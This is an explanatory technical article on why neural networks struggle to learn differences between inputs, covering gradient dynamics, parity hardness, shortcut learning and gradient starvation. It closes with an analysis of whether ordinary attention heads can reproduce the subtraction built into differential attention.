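This happens because the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the weight's input. If the input is 0 in every training example, the gradient is also 0, and the weight stays at its random starting value. To compare the last digits of x and y, the network needs opposite weights on them, but training provides no information about those two weights. When a 1 appears in either position during testing, it adds a random amount to the hidden units. Training for longer or on more even numbers can't fix this, because the gradients for those weights would still be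 0.

A fixed unit that computes |xₙ − yₙ| solves only part of this problem. It correctly outputs 0 for two odd numbers, but it also outputs 0 throughout training, so the weight from it to the next layer gets no gradient either. The network still can't learn that 1010 and 1011 are different.

Marcus's argument is correct, but it doesn't explain Weyde and Kopparti's results. Their vectors were random, so for most vector lengths every bit took both values many times in training.

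### How the encoding changes the result

*Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) accepts the zero-input argument but points out that it applies only to certain encodings. If each object has its own input, which is 1 for that object and 0 for all others, then a new object always uses untrained weights. If each object is a vector of random numbers, every input is nonzero in practically every example, and training adjusts all the weights. Modern language models also represent words as vectors with many nonzero entries.

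Geiger and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units to tell whether two random 10-number vectors were identical. Half of the pairs were identical, no pair appeared twice in training, and the test used only vectors that the network had never seen. Accuracy rose above chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after a little over 1,000 examples. It rose faster when the vectors had first been trained on unrelated yes-or-no properties. Geiger and colleagues also give weights that solve the task exactly, using the same pairs of oppositely weighted units that compute |a − b|.

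Harder versions of the task needed more data. In one, the network had to classify two pairs as alike or different, where alike meant that the items within each pair were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples to learn this. Geiger and colleagues also took a network trained on simple equality and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. This network was better than chance with no further training and nearly perfect within 2,000 examples.

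So ordinary dense layers can learn equality in a form that carries over to entirely new objects. The study doesn't prove that encoding made Weyde and Kopparti's networks fail, because several other things differed. Geiger and colleagues used ten times as many hidden units, searched widely for good settings and reported the best ones. They also supplied new pairs throughout, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing. And two different random vectors usually differ widely in many of their ten numbers, so the test didn't require the network to distinguish nearly equal vectors, which is where exact cancellation would matter.

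### Parity, where gradient descent provably fails

For bits, |a − b| is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. This makes it the smallest nontrivial case of a parity function, which is 1 when an odd number of certain bits are 1. The learner sees n bits and the function's value, and has to find out which bits the value depends on.

With two relevant bits this still takes little computation, but every further bit multiplies the amount needed. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) compares what a network needs to represent a parity of k bits with what it needs to learn it. Representing it takes a number of hidden units proportional to k, regardless of the number of inputs, n. To learn it, in the paper's model of training, the number of examples times the effective width (roughly, how many different features the hidden units compute) must be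 of order n^(k−1). With 1,000 inputs, this product is about 1,000 for two bits, a million for three and 10²⁷ for ten.

The difficulty grows this fast because a partly correct answer doesn't improve the network's predictions. If the bits are written as 1 and −1, a parity is the product of the relevant bits, and any two different parities are uncorrelated. A network that computes the product of nine of the ten relevant bits therefore does no better than one that always outputs 0.

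The part of a weight's average gradient that depends on the target is the target's correlation with some function h of the inputs. The 2ⁿ parities of n inputs are mutually uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with h add up to the average of h². If that average is 1, the average squared correlation with a parity is 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 100, the typical correlation is about 10⁻¹⁵, so even slight noise in the gradient hides it.

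Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that neural networks of size proportional to n can represent every parity, but gradient descent can't learn the class of parities in a number of steps polynomial in n. This holds in the standard theoretical model, where gradient descent uses average slopes that are accurate only up to some error. The researchers also study a simpler kind of model with the same property and prove that, under a condition on the size of the weights, it has no bad local minimum. Learning can still be hard because the loss can be extremely flat around saddle points.

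Gaussian elimination can solve the task easily. Each example gives one linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and solving slightly more than n of these equations usually identifies the relevant bits, much as least squares recovers a linear difference. The impossibility result also depends on averaging. *On the universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) constructs a network that learns parities by SGD with one example per step. Its architecture and starting weights make SGD run a different learning algorithm, which fails when each step averages over many examples. Parities are still hard for ordinary networks to learn in experiments, but Barzilai and Shamir note that the usual theoretical explanation is incomplete.

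They also prove, without this gap, that ordinary SGD on two-layer networks can't learn certain periodic functions from a number of examples that is polynomial in the number of inputs. A periodic function can depend only on a difference. For example, cos(20z) is even and has information exponent 2, like |z|, but the magnitude of its coefficient u₂ is below 10⁻⁸⁴, so the signal is too small to use in practice. Learning a function of a − b can therefore add almost no difficulty or be practically impossible, depending on the function.

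The plain difference a − λb is at the easy end of this range, and the hardness results for parities don't apply to it. At most d linear functions of d independent inputs can be mutually uncorrelated, so the calculation above gives an average squared signal of 1/d, compared with 2⁻ⁿ for parities. A partial solution also reduces the loss. For a − 0.5b with independent inputs, finding only the weight on a removes 80% of it. Furman and colleagues observe that even deep linear networks contain no targets that are hard in the way parities are. Similar inputs slow gradient descent in proportion to the condition number, not exponentially with the number of inputs.

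## Why does training settle on another solution that also fits?

A network can fit its training data perfectly without using the difference if another feature, called a shortcut, predicts the training answers just as well. Both solutions have the same training loss, so which one the network learns depends on the sizes of the inputs, the starting weights and the architecture. If the shortcut doesn't predict the answers in new data, a network that relies on it will be wrong there, however long it trained.

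### The solution with the smallest weights

Suppose a linear layer without a bias receives a shortcut z, with standard deviation 1, and a difference d, with standard deviation 0.1. (The difference of two inputs with variance 1 has this size when their correlation is 0.995.) The correct answer is 10d, and in every training example z happens to equal 10d. The weights then fit perfectly whenever

w_z + 0.1w_d = 1.

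Weights of 0 and 10 use only the difference, weights of 1 and 0 use only the shortcut, and infinitely many other pairs fit too.

Gradient descent from zero always reaches the fitting solution whose weights have the lowest sum of squares. As with too few examples, the weights remain a combination of the training inputs. Any other fitting solution gives the same outputs on those inputs, so it can differ from this one only by a vector at right angles to all of them. That vector is therefore also at right angles to the weights, and by Pythagoras' theorem, adding it increases their sum of squares.

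Here every training input is a multiple of (1, 0.1), so the two weights keep a ratio of 10 to 1. The only fitting weights with that ratio are

w_z = 1/1.01 = 0.990 and w_d = 0.1/1.01 = 0.099.

The difference supplies about 1% of the output and the shortcut, z, supplies the other 99%. If z later varies independently of d, the average squared error is 1.96, almost twice that of a layer that always outputs 0. A layer with a weight of 0 on the shortcut and 10 on the difference would still make no errors, but the sum of its squared weights is 100, compared with 0.99 for the solution that gradient descent finds. The training loss doesn't reveal the problem, because it falls to zero in one step with a step size of 1/1.01.

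When features always move together, the inputs lack the uncorrelated variation needed to tell them apart, and the smallest-weight solution gives each feature a share of the output proportional to its variance. Supplying the difference d as an input therefore helps little unless the designer also rescales it. If the layer receives z, a and b, the difference supplies 0.5% of the output. Replacing a and b with d raises this to 1%, and replacing them with 10d raises it to 50%.

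Yes-or-no labels lead to the same preference. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) summarizes earlier findings that gradient descent tends toward small weights under squared loss and toward a large margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples, under logistic loss. If z is 1 or −1 and d is 0.1 or −0.1, and both always have the same sign as the label, the largest margin again requires the weight on z to be 10 times the weight on d.

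A single linear layer eventually stops using a shortcut that works only most of the time, though it never stops using a perfect one, but this can take thousands of steps. Suppose z has a correlation of 0.95 with the correct answer. Weights of 0 and 10 are now the only perfect solution, and gradient descent does reach it. The first step removes about 90% of the loss, mostly by using z. However, the condition number is about 1,040, so learning the slow direction to within 1% takes about 4,800 steps.

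### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For a label y of 1 or −1 and an output f, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−yf)). Its slope with respect to f has the size

1 / (1 + e^(yf)),

which is also the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. This factor multiplies that example's gradient for every weight in the network. It is 0.5 at the start, when f = 0. Once an easy feature has raised yf to 5, it is 0.0067, so the example's gradient for learning any other feature is about 75 times weaker.

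Under squared loss, the gradient disappears only if the easy feature reproduces the target values, while under cross-entropy the feature only has to put the examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect, in a setting where frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens with two slightly coupled features of unequal strength, assuming weight decay and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. The proof is about the network after training has converged, so longer training wouldn't remove the effect.

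Their simplest demonstration uses a network with 500 hidden ReLU units and two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that followed the shape of the data. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training longer, adding weight decay or using Adam did not bring back the curved boundary.

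In a second experiment, a network had to separate coloured handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from those from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 90% of the images in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. An ordinary network reached 23.7% accuracy on the test data, while one trained with a penalty on large outputs instead of weight decay reached 68.4%.

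The penalty keeps yf from growing, so the gradient for the other features doesn't vanish. The penalized network still learned colour, since both networks scored 9.4% on test images that showed only colour. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

This result is weaker evidence of starvation than it seems. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their settings using the test data. Colour was also more reliable than shape in training, so even an ideal classifier for the training data would have used colour whenever the two indicated different classes. The low test score therefore doesn't show that the network relied on colour more than the training data justified.

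### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between how predictive a feature is, meaning how often it indicates the correct label, and how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. The paper's artificial data contained two correlated features: a core feature, whose sign matched the label in 90% of examples, and a shortcut that was no more reliable.

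Each feature had its own random direction in an input of 100 numbers, and the researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and compared the networks' decisions with those of the best possible classifier. The shortcut bias, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much more a network relies on the shortcut than that classifier does.

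When both features were equally predictive, the networks favored the more available one. When the shortcut was strong enough relative to the core feature, they favored it even if it was less predictive. In an example from Hermann and colleagues, the bias toward the shortcut was 0.53. They also found that this bias was larger in deeper networks when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature.

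The experiments didn't test differences between inputs, but a factor of 64 isn't extreme for such differences. If two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9995, their common component is about 64 times as strong as their difference. A network could then rely on a feature based on the common component even if the difference predicted the label better.

Linear models were nearly unbiased in these experiments, while networks with one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units were biased. The linear result is consistent with the example with weights of 0.990 and 0.099, because the shortcut in that example was perfect, so infinitely many solutions fit. In these experiments, neither feature determined the label or the other feature, so only one weighting of the two was best for a linear classifier. Multiplying a feature by 64 only divides its best weight by 64. Gradient descent may take longer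 to reach that weight, but it should still reach it.

Hermann and colleagues also prove, for an approximation of very wide two-layer networks, that linear networks have no availability bias and ReLU networks do. When features are equally predictive, the ReLU network always favours the more available one. But the proof simplifies the ReLU network's formula, and the bias appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure. The proof supports the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

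The effect also occurred in images. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. It favoured the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. In photographs of birds, it relied on the background more than the background's predictive value justified. Making the background smaller or removing its colour reduced the resulting errors.

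In practice, a shortcut's availability can be hard to separate from its correlation with the true label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises with that correlation.

### Would random guessing find the same solution?

These accounts attribute the preference to gradient descent. A rival explanation, called the volume hypothesis, is that gradient descent hardly matters. Most weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, so even a random search would usually find a simple function. "Volume" refers to how much of the space of possible weights each kind of solution occupies.

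Guess-and-check tests this by drawing random weights until a set fits the training data. In the example with a perfect shortcut, suppose both weights are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Among the draws that fit, w_d has a mean of 0.099 and a standard deviation of about 1. The solution that uses only the difference needs w_d = 10, which is about ten standard deviations from that mean, so guessing would practically never find it.

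Gradient descent from the same random weights gives exactly the same distribution of solutions, because it never changes the component of the initial weights orthogonal to the training inputs. Comparing the two methods on a single linear layer therefore can't show which explanation is right, so the comparison needs networks with more layers.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made a large comparison of this kind. They trained a dense network with two hidden layers a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. They described each trained network by its answers on 100 test images, which allow about 10³⁰ different functions. For random weights, they drew another million samples using an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

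The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of SGD's results and 99.96% of random sampling's. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the preference comes mainly from the architecture and secondarily from SGD.

The agreement is impressive, but the networks may still use different features. Two networks count as the same function if they agree on 100 test images, which came from the same collection as the training images. A layer that uses only the shortcut z and one that uses only the difference d would therefore count as the same function as long as the shortcut works on those images.

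Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested guess-and-check on LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 weights. They trained it to distinguish two classes using 2 to 32 training images. Guessing reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's only when they compared networks with similar losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues note in their slides that SGD does much better without this restriction, because most networks found by guessing have higher losses.

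Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which are large for such a network. Its outputs are then large too, so as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss and its gradient almost vanish. SGD in effect stops early, for the same reason that gradients fade in gradient starvation. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 2,000 networks per method and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7:

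| Method | Starting weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | standard, smaller weights | 96.3% |

The size of the weights didn't affect guessing, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change its classifications. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guessing had found, SGD improved almost all of them, even though they already fitted the training data.

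They also varied the networks' width and depth to see whether this affected both SGD and guessing. Wider networks generalized better with SGD but not with guessing, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Deeper networks generalized worse with guessing, and the same or worse with SGD, which suggests that the architecture itself was responsible. These experiments used at most a few dozen training images, because the compute needed for guessing grows exponentially with the number of images.

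Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that networks need it in some cases but not in others. In their setup, a model must reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple structure from a few weighted sums of its entries. The model is a product of several weight matrices, optionally with nonlinear functions between them.

As the matrices get wider, guess-and-check becomes no better than ignoring the data. The entries of a wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the known sums gives no information about the rest. With two linear layers, gradient descent from small weights still finds the right table. As the number of layers grows, however, guessing becomes nearly perfect, because a long product of random matrices almost always has the simple structure. This second result requires linear layers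 and normalized weights, which may be why Alexander and colleagues found that depth helps guessing while Peleg and Hein found that it hurts.

The newest support for the volume hypothesis comes from Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the random network's error rate on new examples is at most about

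wdWD / n,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. One small network corresponds to a huge number of large ones that compute nearly the same function, and these outweigh the networks that fit the training data but generalize badly.

A ReLU network needs only two hidden units to compute a − b, so w = 2 and d = 1. For W = 1,000 and D = 10, the bound is 20,000/n, although the large network has about 10 million weights. So if a − b is the correct answer, a random network that fits the training data should predict it well from far fewer examples than it has weights. The bound gets worse as W grows, which is consistent with Alexander and colleagues' result for very wide models. But like the experiments, the bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. If a small network can also fit the data by using a shortcut, the theorem doesn't determine which of the two solutions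 the random network will use.

A direct test would use training data that both the shortcut and the difference fit, find some networks with SGD and others by guessing weights at random, and then test them all on data where the shortcut gives wrong answers. If both groups failed equally often, switching optimizers would probably not help. Rescaling the difference or building in the subtraction still could, because more of the weight settings that fit the training data would then use the difference. If only the SGD networks failed, the cause would be how SGD moves through the weights, and changing the optimizer might be enough.

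### When the preference helps

Favouring the shortcut is right if the shortcut is the real cause. Suppose the correct answer in the earlier example is z, and d equals z/10 in training only by coincidence. If d later varies independently of z, the smallest-weight solution has an average squared error of 0.0002, compared with 2 for the solution with weights of 0 on z and 10 on d. A small difference between two similar measurements is also often mostly noise, which a weight of 10 would amplify.

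Pezeshki and colleagues similarly argue that gradient starvation, in which a network fails to learn weaker features, can protect it from overfitting if the dominant features are reliable in both training and testing.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the benefit of a preference for simple functions by varying its strength. Their networks learned yes-or-no functions of seven bits, training on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and testing on the other 64. They called a function simple if its list of 128 answers compresses well. In networks with tanh units, starting from larger random weights weakens this preference. Networks with the weaker preference made many more errors on simple targets than those with the stronger one, and both did badly on very complex targets.

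The preference for simple functions has to be strong because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Without it, a learner would almost always pick a complex function. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), attributes the networks' success to structured data together with a preference that exactly offsets this growth in the number of functions.

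A function can be short to describe and still need large weights. The function 10d is as short to describe as z, and gradient descent doesn't settle on it only because d is small and must be multiplied by a large weight. Evidence that networks tend to learn compressible functions therefore doesn't imply that they tend not to learn differences.

A preference for simple functions is not always useful. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for the activation function that worked best on each task. For image classification, it found functions almost identical to ReLU and the smoother GELU, so the usual preference for simplicity was already close to ideal. On several other tasks, it found functions that favour more complex solutions, and these performed better than ReLU.

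## Could ordinary attention learn the subtraction that differential attention builds in?

Differential attention is the main current example of a built-in weighted difference. An ordinary attention layer with enough heads can represent the same subtraction, apart from two refinements that depend on the input. Models with differential attention reach a lower loss than ordinary models of the same size, but the ordinary models in the developers' comparisons had too few heads to represent all of the differences. The gap in loss may therefore not mean that training fails to find the subtraction.

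### Subtracting one attention map from another

A Transformer treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attention head lets each token collect information from other tokens. Linear layers turn each token into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The head multiplies one token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get a score for each, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The table of weights for all tokens is the attention map A. The head's output is AV, where the rows of V are the values, so each token gets a weighted average of values. The output projection, a linear layer, then combines the outputs of all heads.

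In *Differential Transformer* (2024), the paper that introduced the architecture, each head has two sets of queries and keys, and therefore two maps. Its output is

(A₁ − λA₂)V,

where λ is a number that the model learns.

Suppose a token attends to four words, of which only the first is relevant. The first map gives them weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the second gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. With λ = 0.5, the weights after subtraction are 0.35, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, so the relevant word now has 70% of the total weight instead of 40%. With λ = 0.8, the other three weights become −0.04, which a single softmax can't produce because its outputs are never negative.

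According to the paper, both maps contain similar "attention noise", small weights on many irrelevant words, which the subtraction cancels. In one test, models had to retrieve a fact from the end of a long text. The ordinary Transformer put 9% of its normalized attention on the answer and 49% on irrelevant text, while the differential model put 40% on the answer and 1% on irrelevant text.

### Two heads can do the same

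Take two ordinary heads with the same values V. The output projection has a separate block of weights for each head, W₁ and W₂, so together the heads contribute

A₁VW₁ + A₂VW₂.

If W₁ = W and W₂ = −λW, this equals (A₁ − λA₂)VW, which is the differential head followed by its output block. This is the same identity as for two vectors and a dense layer, with A₁V and A₂V in place of the two vectors.

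The minus sign can be in either the value matrix or the output projection, because only the product of a head's value matrix and its output block matters. For example, the second head could have values of −λV and the same output block as the first. But many language models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory. Heads in the same group can't have values of opposite sign, so the minus sign has to be in an output block.

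The identity also requires enough heads. The 3-billion-parameter models in *Differential Transformer* had either 24 ordinary heads with values of 128 numbers or 12 differential heads with values of 256 numbers. Reproducing one differential head takes four ordinary heads, because each of its two attention maps has to be applied to both halves of the wider values. Reproducing all 12 would take 48 ordinary heads, twice as many as the ordinary model had. The output projection could do the subtraction, but in this comparison the ordinary model has too few heads to supply all the inputs it would need.

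### What a fixed output projection can't reproduce

The first version of the architecture normalizes each head after the subtraction, dividing the head's output by the root mean square of its entries. Doubling the difference therefore leaves the result unchanged. A fixed output projection can't do this normalization, because the divisor differs for every token.

The second version, from January 2026, drops this normalization and computes λ separately for each token and head. A linear layer followed by a sigmoid function maps the token to a value between 0 and 1. The ordinary model's second output block can't change from token to token, as it would have to if λ were 0.2 for one token and 0.9 for the next.

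An ordinary head can roughly imitate a varying λ by putting some of its weight on a token whose value is close to zero. If that token gets 60% of the weight, the remaining 40% acts like λ = 0.4. Trained Transformers often have such tokens, known as attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention but contribute little. Ye and colleagues report that the second version can help eliminate attention sinks, as one would expect if λ takes over their function.

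Ye and colleagues state the equivalence for exact negatives, W₂ = −W₁, which means λ = 1 for every token. In their experiments, a model with this fixed λ had a higher loss than version 2. An ordinary Transformer that learned exact negatives would reproduce this weaker variant. It could instead learn a constant λ below 1. The weights then wouldn't have to be exact negatives, and some of the common component should remain.

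### Version 1: the subtraction helps only with normalization

*Differential Transformer* compares models with 830 million to 13.1 billion parameters, each trained on about 10 billion tokens. According to curves fitted to the results, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matches an ordinary one with 11 billion, and one with 7.8 billion matches 13.1 billion. In a separate comparison of 3-billion-parameter models, a differential model trained on 160 billion tokens did as well as an ordinary one trained on 251 billion. The paper bases its claim that differential attention needs about 65% of the model size or training data on these comparisons. Differential models trained 6% to 12% more slowly than ordinary models of similar size that used a similar number of arithmetic operations.

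The most informative results are for variants with 1.4 billion parameters. The loss here is the average negative logarithm of the model's probability for the correct next token.

| Model | Heads | Normalization of each head | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | no | 3.087 |
| Ordinary, wider heads | 8 | no | 3.088 |
| Ordinary, wider heads | 8 | yes | 3.086 |
| Differential | 8 | yes | 3.062 |
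| Differential | 8 | no | 3.122 |
| Differential, λ starts at 0.8 in every layer | 8 | yes | 3.065 |
| Differential, λ starts at 0.5 in every layer | 8 | yes | 3.066 |

The gain of 0.025 means the differential model's typical probability for the correct token is about 2.5% higher. The three ordinary variants differ from each other by at most 0.002, so the choice of settings probably doesn't explain the gain.

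The results show that the subtraction and the normalization help only in combination. Normalizing the ordinary heads made almost no difference, and without normalization the differential model did worse than the ordinary one by 0.035, which is more than the gain from using both. The paper still concludes from the first result that the gain comes from the differential mechanism and not from normalization, and it attributes the second result to unstable training.

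An ordinary Transformer with enough heads could exactly represent the variant without normalization, but that variant had the highest loss in the table. The variant that did better computes something that a fixed output projection can't. Version 1's success is therefore weak evidence that training fails to find a subtraction that a dense layer can represent.

### Version 2: two assumptions and a missing baseline

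Version 2 doubles the number of query heads from h to 2h but keeps the same number of key and value heads. It pairs query heads that share keys and values, then subtracts one head's output from the other's. This leaves h outputs, so the output projection is the same size as in an ordinary model with h heads. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) write on the project page that they took the parameters for the extra queries from other parts of the model.

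Version 2 removes the normalization of each head for two reasons. First, if a head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens with uncorrelated values, its output shrinks to about 1/90 of the size of a single value. Normalization scales it back up by about 90, which produced very large gradients in large-scale training. Second, version 1 normalized each head mainly because it used wider values and the same λ for all tokens. Version 2 changes both, so it no longer needs the normalization.

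Ye and colleagues trained large models with differential attention on trillions of tokens. After 1 trillion tokens, their loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary Transformer's, and it spiked less often during training. The runs were still in progress when these figures were published. The runs used high learning rates, at which the ordinary model became unstable, so part of the gap might disappear if each model were trained at its own best learning rate.

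They offer two alternative assumptions under which building in the subtraction could be worthwhile. The first is that "such a solution is difficult to learn through optimization", because two sets of weights have to become exact negatives of each other. The second is that an ordinary model does learn the subtraction, so building it in saves parameters. With grouped-query attention, most of an attention layer's parameters are in the query and output matrices, which makes the saving easy to calculate. The table gives the size of each matrix relative to the query matrix of a model with h heads.

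| Model | Query parameters | Output parameters | Total | Differences it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, h heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | h/2 |
| Ordinary, 1.5h heads | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3h/4 |
| Differential version 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | h |
| Ordinary, 2h heads | 2 | 2 | 4 | h |

Version 2 has three units and the ordinary model with 2h heads has four, which matches the reduction of about 25% that Ye and colleagues report. The last column shows the number of differences with a constant λ, assuming that the ordinary model uses all its heads in pairs.

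They also describe four ablations, variants that change one part of the design, without giving loss figures. All four had a higher loss than version 2:

- When they subtracted heads that don't share keys and values, training became much less stable.
- When they removed λ and subtracted the full second map, training stayed about as stable as before. The outputs were very small at the start.
- When they removed the sigmoid, so that λ had no limits, training was less stable, but more stable than with separate keys and values.
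- An ordinary Transformer with 1.5h heads had the same number of parameters as version 2, and its training loss was also higher.

The first ablation shows that a minus sign alone isn't enough. If two heads have separate values, flipping the sign of the second head's values turns A₁V₁ − λA₂V₂ into A₁V₁ + λA₂V₂, so subtracting and adding give the same family of functions. Random starting weights are equally likely to have either sign, so the two versions should train equally well. The variant amounts to adding pairs of heads, with no common component for the subtraction to remove.

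The fourth ablation is a fair comparison of models with equal numbers of parameters, but it doesn't test the first assumption. With 1.5h heads, an ordinary model can form at most three quarters of the differences, so its higher loss may be an approximation error. A direct test needs an ordinary model with 2h heads and a free output projection, and none of the four ablations includes one. The best differential model to compare it with would have a constant λ, because the ordinary model could then represent everything the differential one can. If the ordinary model still had a higher loss, training would have failed to find a solution that the model could represent.

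If the two losses were equal, one could check the output weights to see whether the ordinary model had learned to subtract. This means flattening the output blocks of two heads in the same group into vectors and computing the cosine between them, which is −1 if the blocks are exact negatives. For a head width of 128 and a model width of 3,072, each block has 393,216 weights, so the cosine between two random blocks would typically be within about 0.002 of zero, and even a weak tendency toward opposite signs would be visible. The model might also reach the same loss without subtracting at all, which neither assumption covers.

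### Why opposite output weights might develop slowly

The requirement for exact negatives is probably not the main difficulty, just as it was the easy part for a single linear layer with fixed inputs. The contribution of two heads with shared values also splits into a sum and a difference:

A₁VW₁ + A₂VW₂ = ½(A₁ + A₂)V(W₁ + W₂) + ½(A₁ − A₂)V(W₁ − W₂).

If the two attention maps are similar, the first term has much larger inputs than the second, so the two blocks should cancel fairly precisely long before their difference is large enough to be useful.

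A Transformer, unlike a single linear layer, also has to learn the attention maps A₁ and A₂. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradients for W₁ and W₂ are then (A₁V)ᵀG and (A₂V)ᵀG. Early in training both maps are close to uniform, so these gradients are nearly equal and the two blocks move in nearly the same direction. A differential head has only one block, with gradient ((A₁ − λA₂)V)ᵀG, so there is no shared movement to undo.

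The maps themselves also receive different gradients. *Differential Transformer* derives an extra factor of −λ in the gradients for the second map's queries and keys. If more attention to some word in the first map would lower the loss, less attention to it in the second map would too. From the first step, training therefore pushes the two maps apart. In an ordinary model, W₁ and W₂ start out random and unrelated, so the two maps receive unrelated gradients and start to work as a pair only once their output blocks happen to point in opposite directions. This makes the first assumption more plausible than the requirement for exact negatives does, but it applies only to the start of training and doesn't show where training ends.

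*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) also finds theoretically that heads go through a shared phase before they diverge. The model has to output the one token in a sequence that contains a signal, while the rest are pure noise. SGD trains several heads, and the model averages their outputs. If each token has D numbers, the heads first align together with the signal's average direction, which takes on the order of D examples. They begin to differ only after about D log D examples. In a simulation with D = 10,000 and two heads, this second phase started about ten times later than the first. The heads then learned the remaining directions in order, from the largest variance to the smallest.

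This delay is modest, and the model has no output projection, so it can't be used to test whether output blocks of opposite sign develop. But Sagitova and colleagues also tested a variant in which each head has a learned, constant weight. They prove that if the signal can point in opposite directions, this variant's error can't approach zero, however strong the signal is. The error does approach zero as the signal gets stronger in a variant whose heads can be switched off for a particular input. In their setting, an ordinary model lacks a weight for each head that depends on the input, which version 2 supplies through λ.

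### What trained differential models do differently

The weights of version 1 weren't public, so Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own 0.4-billion-parameter models on about 30 billion tokens. They found three differences from an ordinary Transformer.

Differential heads gave negative weights to a substantial share of tokens. For example, in a sentence where the model had to work out who received something, one head gave the giver's name a negative weight. The two attention maps were similar overall but less so for the most important tokens, which fits the idea that subtracting them cancels a common component. In most layers, attention was less sparse than in the ordinary model, with fewer weights close to zero, contrary to the original paper's account.

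The heads were also less redundant, meaning their attention maps and outputs resembled each other less. Version 1 has fewer, wider heads than an ordinary Transformer, but this doesn't seem to be the cause, because the heads of an ordinary model remained redundant when Kong and colleagues gave it half as many heads of twice the width.

The third difference was in the curvature of the loss. The differential model's loss curved downward in far fewer directions, which indicates a more nearly convex surface and possibly easier training. Fixing λ instead of learning it removed most of this advantage and made training less stable. A model with fixed λ still has the built-in subtraction, so the subtraction alone can't explain the improvement.

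A single head of ordinary attention can't give a token a negative weight, but two heads with opposite output blocks can do so in the layer's total output. The first finding therefore shows that the two architectures learned different functions, but not why. The practical gain was also small, with the differential model averaging 42.9% on 11 benchmarks and the ordinary one 42.4%. Individual scores rose by up to 5 points and fell by up to 6.5, so an average gain of half a point is weak evidence of an improvement.

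The lower loss may come from a differential head's ability to output almost nothing, rather than from subtraction itself. Ye and colleagues point out that an ordinary head always has to output something. If the values are uncorrelated and have a root mean square of 1, the root mean square of the head's output is the square root of the sum of the squared attention weights, which lies between 1/√n and 1 for n tokens. For a differential head, it can range from 0 to √2, and they found the lower limit of zero particularly important. Other designs also let a head output almost nothing. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, and other models multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. If these methods gave the same improvement, the cause would be the ability to switch heads off. The preference for a learned or token-dependent λ also suggests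 this explanation.

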